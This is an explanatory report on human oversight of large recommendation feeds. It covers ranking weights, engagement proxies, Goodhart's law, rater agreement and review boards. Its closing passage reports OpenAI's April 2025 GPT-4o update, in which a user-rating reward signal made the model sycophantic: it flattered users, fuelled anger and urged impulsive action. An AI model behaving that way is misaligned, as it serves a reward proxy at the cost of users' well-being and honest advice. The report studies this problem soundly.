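# Human oversight of large recommendation platforms and the problem of judging whether they serve users' well-being

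## How large recommendation systems work and who oversees them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user of an online service sees. Unlike a search engine, it doesn't need the user to enter a query. On a social platform such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok, it produces the feed, the stream of posts or videos that appears when someone opens the app. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces these systems back to filtering tools of the 1990s. Music services, news sites and online shops now also use them.

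Most large social platforms earn their money from advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer and come back more often. Their recommender systems therefore rely heavily on engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a working group of academics and people from industry and civil society, describes maximizing predicted engagement as one of the most common designs. A feed that holds people's attention may or may not be good for them. Platform staff, regulators, courts, researchers and users all have some role in finding out whether it is, but they see very different parts of the system.

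### One request for a feed

Most platforms keep their designs confidential. The main exception is X, formerly Twitter, which first published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and has released newer versions since. Its system follows the same broad sequence as other platforms' systems, so it is a convenient guide to what happens between a user opening the app and seeing the first post.

Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules before any request arrives. Billions of items can remain. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) gives that figure for Explore, the page where Instagram users look for new things. No system can analyse that many items closely each time someone opens an app, so the first step, retrieval, is a quick, rough search for candidates, meaning items that might suit this user now.

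X's candidate posts are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers, according to the description that X (2026) published with its code. To find the posts by strangers, one neural network converts the user's past activity into a list of numbers, and a second converts every post into a list of the same kind. The system then retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that the 2023 version gathered about 1,500 candidates per request, roughly half of them from followed accounts. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked accounts and posts that are too old. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found an age limit of 48 hours in the code that X released in 2025.

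Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining candidate in each of several ways. X's 2026 model produces fifteen probabilities, including the chance that the user will like, reply to, repost, pause on or report the post, or follow or block its author. The main input is the record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared.

Instagram estimates "how likely you are to enjoy this post". Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* lists the signals behind the estimate, including whether the user likes, comments on or reshares the post and how long they spend on it. This behaviour serves as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for enjoyment, a feeling that is hard to measure.

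The system now has to turn many probabilities into one number, because a feed needs an order. The usual method is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the predicted probabilities of the n actions, w₁ to wₙ are the weights that set how much each action counts, and S is the item's score for this user. The weighted sum is the ranking target, the quantity that engineers build the system to increase. Weights can be negative. On X, a high predicted chance of a block, mute or report lowers a post's score.

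The system then sorts the candidates by score, with some late adjustments. For example, X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author so that one person does not fill the screen. The user receives the top of the list.

The app then records what the user does and uses those records to make predictions for later requests. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), a study of one of China's largest short-video platforms, notes that in this loop the system gathers responses only to what it shows. If it underestimates a user's interest in some kind of video, it seldom shows that kind and so collects little of the evidence that would correct the estimate. Well-meant changes enter the same loop, and the paper gives this as the reason bedtime-reminder videos on the platform increased late-night use.

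### People choose the weights

The probabilities in the score are forecasts that can be checked against users' later behaviour. The weights determine how much each predicted action counts, and no record of past clicks can establish, for example, how many likes a reply is worth. Li and Gao call this part of the system "a judgment made by the platform" and note that a platform can easily change it.

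X's 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. In August 2026, X published weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. The following example shows the effect of such a change on two posts, using invented predictions and keeping the weights for likes and reposts at their 2023 values.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
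| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a repost | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.255 | 0.305 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5.0 | 0.170 | 0.135 |

Post B, which is more likely to start a conversation, ranks first under the old reply weight, but Post A ranks first under the new one. The order changes only because somebody decided to value replies differently; the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. Platforms often change such weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out, so a published list of them soon goes out of date.

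Companies choose the weights differently, or at least describe the choice differently. Luo and colleagues report that business goals determine the weights on the Chinese platform. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) acknowledges that no single prediction perfectly measures a post's value to a user, and says that the company combines predictions from behaviour with others that draw on survey answers.

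Some recommender systems have no short list of weights to publish. In one design that the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes, staff assign a value to each kind of past behaviour, such as a follow or a like, and a neural network then learns to predict the value of showing a given item to a given user. People still decide what counts and by how much, but they do so earlier, when they label the training data, which makes the decision harder for outsiders to find.

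### What "good for users" could mean

Well-being, or how well a person's life is going, is the broadest standard one could use to judge a feed. Stray and colleagues warn that researchers agree little on how to define it. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people questions, and the questions cover rather different things.

Some measures of well-being concern momentary feeling, meaning how happy, anxious or bored a person is at a particular time or over a day. For example, Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to answer the question "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" on a scale from 0 to 10.

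Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of their life. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, gives a well-studied question for measuring it, which people answer with a number from 0 to 10: "how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Answers correlate with how people make major decisions, and the question is about equally reliable across cultures. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), close to 90% of its member states collect life-satisfaction data in national household surveys.

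The OECD (2025) guidelines for such surveys add a further component, eudaimonia, roughly a sense that one's life has purpose. They provide a separate set of questions for mental health, which here covers conditions such as depression and anxiety. On the Patient Health Questionnaire, a common screening form for depression, people report how often in the past two weeks they have been bothered by "feeling down, depressed, or hopeless".

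Community well-being describes the circumstances of a group, whose members may be neighbours or people who share a chat room. Measures of it combine statistics, such as life expectancy or the homicide rate, with survey answers. The Gallup World Poll, for instance, asks people whether they "feel safe walking alone at night" in the city or area where they live. A platform could affect that answer even among people who never use it, if content on the platform leads to violence in their town.

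One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. Watching funny videos in the evening may make someone happier that day, but if the habit cuts into their sleep for months, it may worsen their mental health. A reported improvement in "well-being" is therefore hard to interpret unless the platform states what question it asked and what period the answers cover.

A prosocial outcome is an effect that improves relations between people, such as more trust or less hostility between political groups. The World Values Survey has long measured trust by asking whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. American election surveys measure political hostility by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Researchers call the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party affective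 polarization. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. Affective polarization needs to be measured separately from life satisfaction, because a person can be content with life and still despise the other party's supporters.

### Who can see, judge and change a feed

Human oversight means that people examine what a system does, judge it against a purpose, and have the power to change or stop it. All three are necessary. An outsider who finds a fault must persuade someone with authority over the ranking to fix it, and an executive with that authority may never learn of the fault if they see only total viewing time.

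**Product teams**, the engineers, analysts and managers who run a feed, see the most. They have the code, the weights, the activity logs, the survey answers and the results of A/B tests, which are randomized experiments that compare users given a changed version with the rest. They can also alter the ranking directly. They judge the system by metrics that they typically choose themselves. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, Google or Spotify, write that when a change improves one metric and lowers another, groups inside the company negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. Companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, so a team may have data that point to a harm but little incentive to act on them.

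**Executives** set the teams' goals. Stray recounts how Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2018 that he was changing the product teams' goal from finding relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions". Few people outside a company could have made a change that large. But executives usually see the system through summaries their staff prepare, and they answer to investors as well as users.

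**Regulators** see what the law lets them demand, and they judge whether a company has met its legal duties. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks. Under the DSA, regulators can fine a company or make it explain the design and logic of its recommender system. American law is more scattered. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counted more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 states during 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and opponents challenged many of those in court.

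**Courts** act only when somebody brings a case. A judge can then order a company to hand over internal documents that few other outsiders see. The court decides whether the company broke the law, which is a narrower question than whether its feed is good for people. If it did, the court may award damages or order the company to change what it does. In the United States, judges are still working out how far ranking decisions are protected by the constitutional right to free speech and by Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for much of what users post.

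**Outside researchers** often know more than anyone else about measuring well-being, and they do not depend on the platform's revenue, but they have a limited view of the platform and no authority over it. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) observe in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that platforms routinely run controlled tests while outsiders have only restricted access to the results. Published code gives researchers only part of the picture. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 release, some 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished feed and recorded 13 points where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that the release did not contain. All 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, and X kept the real values elsewhere, so the researchers could establish which actions the system predicted but not which ones it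 rewarded. X published weights in August 2026, after releasing that version of the code. Researchers who find a problem can publish it, but they rely on someone with authority to respond.

**Users** see only their own feed. They know best how it makes them feel, but they cannot know how a different one would have made them feel. They have limited control over what they are shown. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes a "Not Interested" option for single posts and a "Tune Your Algorithm" feature for requesting more or less of a kind of content. These controls change one person's recommendations but not the company's ranking target. Users can also stop using the platform.

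### The arithmetic of scale

Even a group of overseers with complete access, good judgement and full authority could not review a large platform's recommendations one by one. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied has over 400 million daily users. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day, of which the user watches about 120 for five seconds or longer. At 400 videos per user, the platform makes about 160 billion recommendations a day.

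Checking one day's output at ten seconds per item would take 1.6 trillion seconds. To keep up, the platform would need about 56 million reviewers, each working eight hours a day without a break.

Reviewing each video once is a far smaller task, since many people receive the same video, and platforms do something like this when they moderate content. But a single review doesn't establish whether recommending the video does good, because that depends on who receives it and what else that person has been watching. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a user with an eating disorder, who might be harmed by dieting videos that don't affect most other viewers. A ten-second review also would not reveal a video's effect on someone's sleep or mood a month later.

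Oversight at this scale therefore has to rely on samples, summary measures and experiments. From a random sample of 1,000 recommendations, reviewers can estimate how common a visible feature such as hostile language is, to within about three percentage points, whether the total is a million or 160 billion. But a sample of that size would almost certainly miss a harm that occurs once in a million recommendations, even though that would be 160,000 times a day on this platform.

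Summary measures, such as average viewing time or average satisfaction, can cover far more users than reviewers could follow, but they can mislead about particular groups. In an example from Stray and colleagues, if older people read more slowly, time spent on an item will exaggerate their satisfaction with it. Averages also don't show which way the cause runs. If heavy users of a platform are less happy than light users, the feed may have made them unhappy, or unhappy people may scroll more. The most direct way to separate those explanations is to assign users at random to different feeds. This requires access to a platform's users and its recommender system, as Pappalardo and colleagues point out, and the platforms control both.

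## Why clicks and viewing time do not show what is good for people

A platform that runs randomized experiments can still misread the results if it measures the wrong thing. Most of its data are records of behaviour. To learn what is good for users from those records, it has to assume that people's choices show what they prefer, which economists call the revealed-preference assumption. If this assumption holds, an extra ten minutes in the app means the feed has improved.

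A feed that people watch for longer can do them less good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Benefit here means what a user gains beyond what they would have gained by doing something else. A user would watch feed A for 20 minutes and gain 2 units of benefit a minute, or 40 in all. The same user would watch feed B for 50 minutes, gaining 1 unit a minute for the first 20 minutes and losing 0.5 a minute for the other 30, when they are tired but keep scrolling. The total for feed B is 20 − 15 = 5 units. A system that maximizes viewing time would choose feed B, although feed A does the user eight times as much good.

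### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare those last 30 minutes to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl without really meaning to. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, which makes matters worse. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

Their mathematical model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. System 2 decides whether to open the app. After that, the user moves straight on to the next item as long as each one appeals to system 1, and system 2 can decide whether to leave only when one doesn't.

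Four quantities determine what happens:

- p, or moreishness, is the chance that an item appeals to system 1.
- q, or span, is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- v, or value, is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. Until system 2 has had enough, the user watches 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Later items bring no benefit and still cost W, but the user keeps watching until one fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1−p) items on average. Session length T and benefit S are therefore, on average:

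T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If S would be negative, system 2 never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the benefit, but the platform can observe only the length. The table applies the formulas to four feeds, all with v = 3 and W = 1, and rounds the results.

| Feed | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
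|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Longer span | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 10 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

Lengthening the span and adding moreishness both double session length, but lengthening the span doubles the user's benefit, while adding moreishness halves it. An A/B test that recorded only session length could not distinguish the two changes. With the extremely moreish feed, a session would last 34 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, so the user stays away, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to going "cold turkey". As the platform increases moreishness, engagement climbs steadily and then suddenly drops to zero. If the platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

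The platform in this model aims to help its users but has no data on how much they benefit. A charity that built a browser add-on to re-rank people's feeds based on their past activity would face the same difficulty, so removing the advertising motive alone would not solve the problem.

Engagement can also be a good guide to what benefits users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing benefit. If the most engaging feed is worse for users than the best feed, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or have a longer span and lower value per item, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Some content is both gripping and enjoyable, and showing more of it helps users up to a point, then harms them.

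A platform therefore needs to know what kind of content it has. It can't tell this from behaviour within a session, but it can find clues in other records. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

The model contains no measurements of any real feed. It assumes that users don't change, and so never form habits, and that they can correctly estimate what they will gain from a visit. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that large volumes of behavioural data over-represent fast, emotional reactions, which gives some reason to expect real data to lean towards system 1. Experiments are needed to find out how closely any particular platform resembles the bowl of chips.

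### Goodhart's law

Viewing time might be a fair indicator of benefit until a platform starts ranking content by it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

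*Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four ways in which this happens, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. All four can affect a feed:

- The proxy is imperfect, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing the largest errors. A basketball team that drafted players on height alone would make this mistake.
- The proxy and the goal part company at extremes. An hour of viewing may indicate more enjoyment than ten minutes, but nine hours a day more likely indicates a problem.
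- The proxy accompanies the goal without causing it, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, note that once videos on Twitter began to play automatically, a recorded view presumably became a weaker signal.
- People game the proxy. Publishers write misleading headlines to win clicks, and clickbait, as Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* puts it, exists entirely in the gap between what users click and what they value.

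The damage from ranking posts by engagement depends on how the errors in that measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law* uses a very simple model in which a measure equals the true goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law is weak, and high scores remain a usable guide. If huge errors are much more common than huge benefits, the items at the very top are there because of error, and among them higher scores go with lower benefits. This matters for feeds because users see only the top of a long list. A platform could check a random sample of posts, find that engagement tracks benefit quite well, and still be wrong about the posts it shows.

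### Leaving things off the list

One response is to add more measures to the ranking target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if the target still leaves out things that matter. In one example, the designer of a recommender system cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The target includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is hard to measure and community well-being is extremely hard. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, the example assumes that the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100.

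Suppose a recommendation system aims to raise the sum of revenue and engagement quality, which start at 1 each. Diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total of 16, and none of the four can fall below zero. As the system raises its target, it can reach a point where all four stand at 5 and the total is 20. But the target can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. The target has risen throughout, from 2 to about 14.1, so anyone watching only the target would think the system was steadily improving.

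Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a target that leaves out anything people care about will eventually make them arbitrarily worse off, whatever algorithm is used. The proof assumes that resources are limited, so that increasing one thing indefinitely means reducing another, and that returns diminish, so that these trades become worse the further they go. It also assumes that at least one of the omitted things can fall very low and that the system keeps pursuing the same target.

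User attention is certainly limited. It's less clear that well-being can keep falling, because miserable users may leave and platforms often change their weights. The theorem is therefore a warning about leaving a target in place for too long. It can't predict when, or whether, gains on a given platform will turn into losses.

The paper offers two remedies. One is to stop the system from affecting anything the target leaves out, which is hard when nobody has a full list of those things. The other is to let people revise the target regularly. In the model, revision guarantees improvement if people always target what matters most at that moment, the system wastes no resources, and it doesn't change things faster than people can respond. The model also assumes that the person revising the target can see the current state of everything that matters, including well-being, which overseers of a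 real platform can't easily see.

### Checking whether a measure fits its name

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or quality of life, which they call constructs. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is named for. For example, a mathematics test that mainly rewards fast reading lacks construct validity.

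Milli and colleagues treat a recommendation's value to the user as a construct, something that cannot be measured directly. They take five kinds of evidence from the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing and apply them to recommender systems. All three worked for Twitter, one as an intern, one as a paid consultant and one on staff.

| Kind of evidence | What a platform would check |
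|---|---|
| Content | Whether the recorded behaviour covers enough of the concept. Clicks alone would not. |
| Cognitive processes | Whether people act for the reasons the platform assumes. Twitter users sometimes marked a post as a favourite to bookmark it or to end a conversation. |
| Internal structure | Whether the parts of the measure relate as expected. Marking a post as a favourite should indicate more value than a click. |
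| Relations with other variables | Whether the measure predicts what users say in surveys about the content they value. |
| Consequences | Whether more users complain or leave after the platform starts ranking by the measure. |

They then built a measure of value for Twitter's recommended notifications, using three days of data. They assumed that anyone who pressed "See less often" on a notification did not value it, and used a statistical model to infer how strongly each other action indicated value. Every notification started with a 50% chance of being valuable. A click raised this to 65% and a reply to 93%.

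A slightly different version of the model gave a figure of 32% after a click, which made a click evidence that the user did *not* value the notification. The researchers traced this to the fact that people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it, which this version left out. Both versions used the same data, so the inferred value of a click depended heavily on the designers' assumptions.

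Milli and colleagues did not report whether their measure increased engagement. Higher engagement can't show that a measure works if the measure is supposed to differ from engagement. They focused on internal structure, one of the five kinds of evidence, so the study doesn't establish that choosing notifications this way made anyone better off.

Such checks are still unusual. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that research on recommender systems still treats behaviour as truth and rewards systems for reproducing past choices. They cite a review of studies from 2017 to 2022 that dealt specifically with evaluation, 32% of which used a single metric.

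### The case for trusting people's choices

Defenders of engagement can accept that every proxy is flawed and still argue that people's own choices are the best evidence. Using TikTok is voluntary, and regular users have tried it hundreds of times, know their own lives better than any researcher does, and can easily switch to another app. A nurse who watches silly videos for an hour after a night shift may be spending that time exactly as she wants to. An expert who calls the hour wasted is being paternalistic by putting their own taste in place of hers. If a platform did the same, one company would be deciding how hundreds of millions of people ought to spend their evenings.

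Some evidence supports this view. Partnership on AI points out that a system with no engagement has no users, and that engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest news organizations such as the BBC. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalized rankings gave consumers substantial gains over a standard bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. People usually buy more deliberately than they scroll, so the result may not apply to social feeds.

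The two-system model also partly supports the defenders. System 2 decides whether to open the app, so anyone who opens it expects to gain. Even feed B in the opening example gives its user 5 units, which is better than nothing. Repeated visits are therefore some evidence that a service is worth having, but they don't show that its feed is the best one available, because a user who has only had feed B can't compare it with feed A.

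Critics reply that choices are a poor guide when people have trouble controlling them. Stray cites research on television which found that people with limited self-control watch more than they think is best, and have lower well-being than they could have. He also cites a review of addicted social media users, who had typically tried to cut down and failed. The television finding is a correlation, and people who are already addicted may differ from everyone else. But helping people who try to stop and can't is hardly an imposition. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) argues that a system that accounts for temptation serves users' own desires without imposing an outside morality. Any designer, including one who ranks by behaviour, has to decide which desires to serve.

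A defender of clicks and viewing time can still ask why people's plans should count for more than their enjoyment of a video. People who say they want to watch documentaries may say so because they feel they ought to. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that plans should count for more, and their mathematics does not prove this assumption.

Habit weakens the argument from repeated visits. Uğurel and Yabe note that people keep to habitual patterns even when better options exist. If yesterday's use makes today's visit automatic, opening the app is no longer a considered choice, and it no longer follows from the model that every visitor expects to gain. Users could try to retrain the feed through their behaviour, but in the model of *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), a user whose impulses favour the wrong content can steer the system away from it only by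 using the service less.

Social pressure is another reason people's choices can differ from their preferences. A teenager whose classmates arrange everything on one app loses a great deal by leaving alone, yet might be glad if everyone left together. The teenager may stay to avoid being left out, so staying is little evidence that the feed is any good. Researchers have looked for this kind of social pressure in experiments where they pay people to stop using a platform. Users' choices also don't show whether the service harms people who don't use it.

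Viewing records can't settle this dispute. To justify an engagement target, a platform would have to show that people who have tried both a more engaging feed and a less engaging one still pick the more engaging one when they choose before they start scrolling. It would also have to show that they keep using the service when leaving is easy and their friends can leave with them. Critics would have to show that some feasible alternative leaves people better off, by a standard those people accept and by enough to matter. Users' regrets are not enough to show this because, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, nobody regrets time on a platform they never open, even though staying away may mean missing something worthwhile.

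### Someone has to choose the measure

Even if everyone agreed to stop ranking by engagement, somebody would still have to choose a replacement. The outcomes people care about can conflict, and a gain today may lead to a loss later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that what pleases chatbot users in the moment may not benefit them over time. A measure can also improve for a bad reason. Stray warns that measured polarization might fall only because minority voices have gone silent.

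People also disagree about what a good life is. A devout parent, a political campaigner and a pensioner living alone may want very different things from a feed, and no experiment can establish which of them is right. A platform can't avoid the question by keeping engagement as its target, because that target favours whatever holds attention.

Giving users control over their own feeds would respect these differences, and Stray considers such control essential but not sufficient. Staff who run recommender systems told a Partnership on AI workshop that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust the settings. Choices that suit each person can also add up to a result that is bad for the group.

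Stray therefore proposes a collective process. It draws on what Iyad Rahwan calls society-in-the-loop control, which means building the values of society as a whole into the way algorithms with social effects are governed. The process has four steps:

1. **Involve the community.** The company identifies the people its system affects and gives them a say.
2. **Choose a metric.** Together they decide which aspect of well-being matters most and how to measure it, using an established measure where one fits.
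3. **Use it.** The company judges the product team by the metric, puts the metric into the ranking target, or does both. Judging the team allows for changes that no weight could produce, such as replacing the ranked feed with a simple chronological list.
4. **Evaluate and adapt.** The company finds out what happened to people and changes the metric if it causes harm, if people start gaming it or if circumstances change.

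By the time Stray wrote, Facebook and YouTube had already added survey-based measures to their rankings, but he found no record that either company had consulted the people it meant to benefit. Said and colleagues also want users and others affected by recommender systems to help set the systems' goals.

Stray's main working example of such participation is a small one, in which researchers helped a food charity design a system for matching donations with volunteer drivers and local organizations that distribute the food. People from each group built a model of the trade-offs they preferred, such as a driver's travel time against the poverty of a neighbourhood. For each donation, the system ranks the possible matches according to everyone's models and picks one by a voting rule. The groups were easy to identify, and their members could take part directly.

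On a global platform, it isn't obvious who the community is. If it is every user, an average can hide serious harm in one city. It could be the residents of that city, people of a certain age, or people who never use the platform but are affected by it. Readers of news belong to several overlapping communities. Stray writes that each definition "is a choice about who counts" and that companies should make the choice explicit before they begin. He leaves open how to choose representatives for a billion people and what to do when the groups they represent want different things. If the company picks the representatives, it can influence which measure they choose.

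## People reviewing outputs: raters, expert testers and review boards

The most direct way to check whether a system meets a chosen standard is to have people look at what it produces. Platforms pay raters to score samples of posts or videos, and some companies ask expert testers to try a new version before release. Meta funds a board that hears appeals about individual posts. All of these people can notice things that a record of clicks doesn't contain, such as cruelty in a joke or bad medical advice.

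### Paid raters and written guidelines

A rating programme needs written guidelines that turn a broad idea, such as quality, into questions a rater can answer about one item. The company draws a sample of items, sends each one to several raters and combines their answers.

YouTube has outside contractors assess search results, recommendations and individual videos under the same public guidelines that Google uses for its search engine, according to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*. A separate group of reviewers removes videos that break the site's rules. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* adds that each video the contractors evaluate receives up to nine opinions and that some subjects require certified experts, such as doctors for videos about specific medical treatments.

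The raters' work includes identifying "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking the rules but don't. Automated systems then search the site for such videos and limit their spread, so the raters' judgments affect many recommendations that no rater sees. YouTube reports that its 2019 changes led to a 70% drop that year in Americans' viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. The figure relies on YouTube's own definition of borderline and measures only viewing.

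Unclear instructions limit how consistent raters can be. In 2017 BuzzFeed News interviewed ten current and former contractors who rated videos for YouTube's search system and reported that the guidelines were confusing and sometimes contradictory.

### How often raters agree

If two raters often disagree, the guidelines may be vague or the questions may be hard. The simplest check is the percentage of items on which they agree. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether the chatbot's answers about mental health were desirable, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

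It is hard to tell from a percentage alone whether that is good, because people who rated at random would also agree quite often. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement. The expected rate, pₑ, is how often the raters would agree if they kept their usual proportions of good and bad ratings but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

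Suppose two raters agree on 74% of items. If each calls half the items harmful, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.48. If each calls only 15% harmful, chance would produce 74.5% agreement, and kappa falls just below zero. Raw agreement is even more misleading on a feed where nearly everything is harmless. If two raters each flag a different 1% of items, they agree on 98% of the items without agreeing that any one item is harmful.

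Raters can also agree with one another and still be wrong. If nine raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, because many of the errors cancel out. But if their guidelines treat a calm tone as a sign of reliability, all nine could approve the same calm, false medical advice.

### What a rating of one item leaves out

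YouTube says that its evaluators help it understand how "an average viewer" might perceive a video. An average viewer's perception is a poor guide to harms that depend on the person, such as the effect dieting videos can have on people vulnerable to eating disorders.

Raters who score sampled items also have almost no chance of noticing when one person repeatedly receives similar videos. The platform that Luo and colleagues studied has 400 million daily users. If each user received the same number of videos, a random sample of 1,000 recommendations would include two made to the same person only about once in 800 samples. Raters could score every item correctly and never learn that someone had received forty dieting videos in a row.

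The platform could instead sample users and have a rater review everything each one received in a week. At 400 videos a day and ten seconds per video, that would take nearly eight hours per user. The rater would also see a stranger's private viewing history, and would still have to guess how that person was doing.

Chatbot developers have run into the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after signs of distress, even if those signs came up in a separate conversation. Slow effects are even harder to catch, because a rater could give high marks to every answer while the harm builds up. Denton and colleagues cite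 a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI while their expertise gradually eroded.

### Small errors that compound

Companies often describe their human checks as keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a person examines part of an automated process. In *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025) argue that in recommender systems such checks can miss, and may even cause, "cascade" failures, in which several trivial errors build into a serious one.

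In their account, people mostly judge the quality of the data a system learns from or the items it retrieves. When a rater misjudges some of these, the system learns a poor association, and its next recommendations are slightly worse but still look reasonable. Over time, the system and its users move towards less and less valuable material, but people reviewing single recommendations have little reason to object at any stage.

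A gradual decline in a feed's usefulness would be hard to notice for a reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it. If each of twenty updates made the feed 2% less useful, the reviewer would see a 2% difference each time, but the feed would end up about a third less useful than at the start. Comparing the latest version with the one from twenty updates ago would reveal the decline.

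Kennedy and colleagues base their argument on reasoning in a workshop position paper, and did not measure cascades in any recommender system. Their most striking figure comes from European Commission research on algorithmic decision-making, in which human overseers gave correct oversight only about half the time, mainly because they put their organization's goals ahead of principles of responsible AI. Judging videos or search results is a different task, so the rate for feeds could be much better or worse.

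A content moderation case shows one human error spreading through an automated system. Meta had put a political cartoon in a database of images for automatic removal. The cartoon showed Colombian police officers beating a man. The Verge Today reports that 215 people appealed when their posts disappeared, and 98% of the appeals succeeded. Those appeals restored individual posts, but Meta left the cartoon in the database until its Oversight Board took up the case. A single repeated mistake is simpler than the gradual decline that Kennedy and colleagues describe, and this one concerned removal, not ranking.

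They recommend that designers decide what human checkers should achieve and find out whether people can do it. Otherwise the checkers risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot writes its answers instead of selecting items from a list, but its developers also have to rely on proxies for what is good for users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company released a product even though its own reviewers had noticed a problem.

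OpenAI refines a model by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The weight given to each signal affects the result, much as the weights in a ranking target affect a feed. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also included changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

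A new OpenAI model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that changes to the model had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. User ratings can favour agreeable answers.

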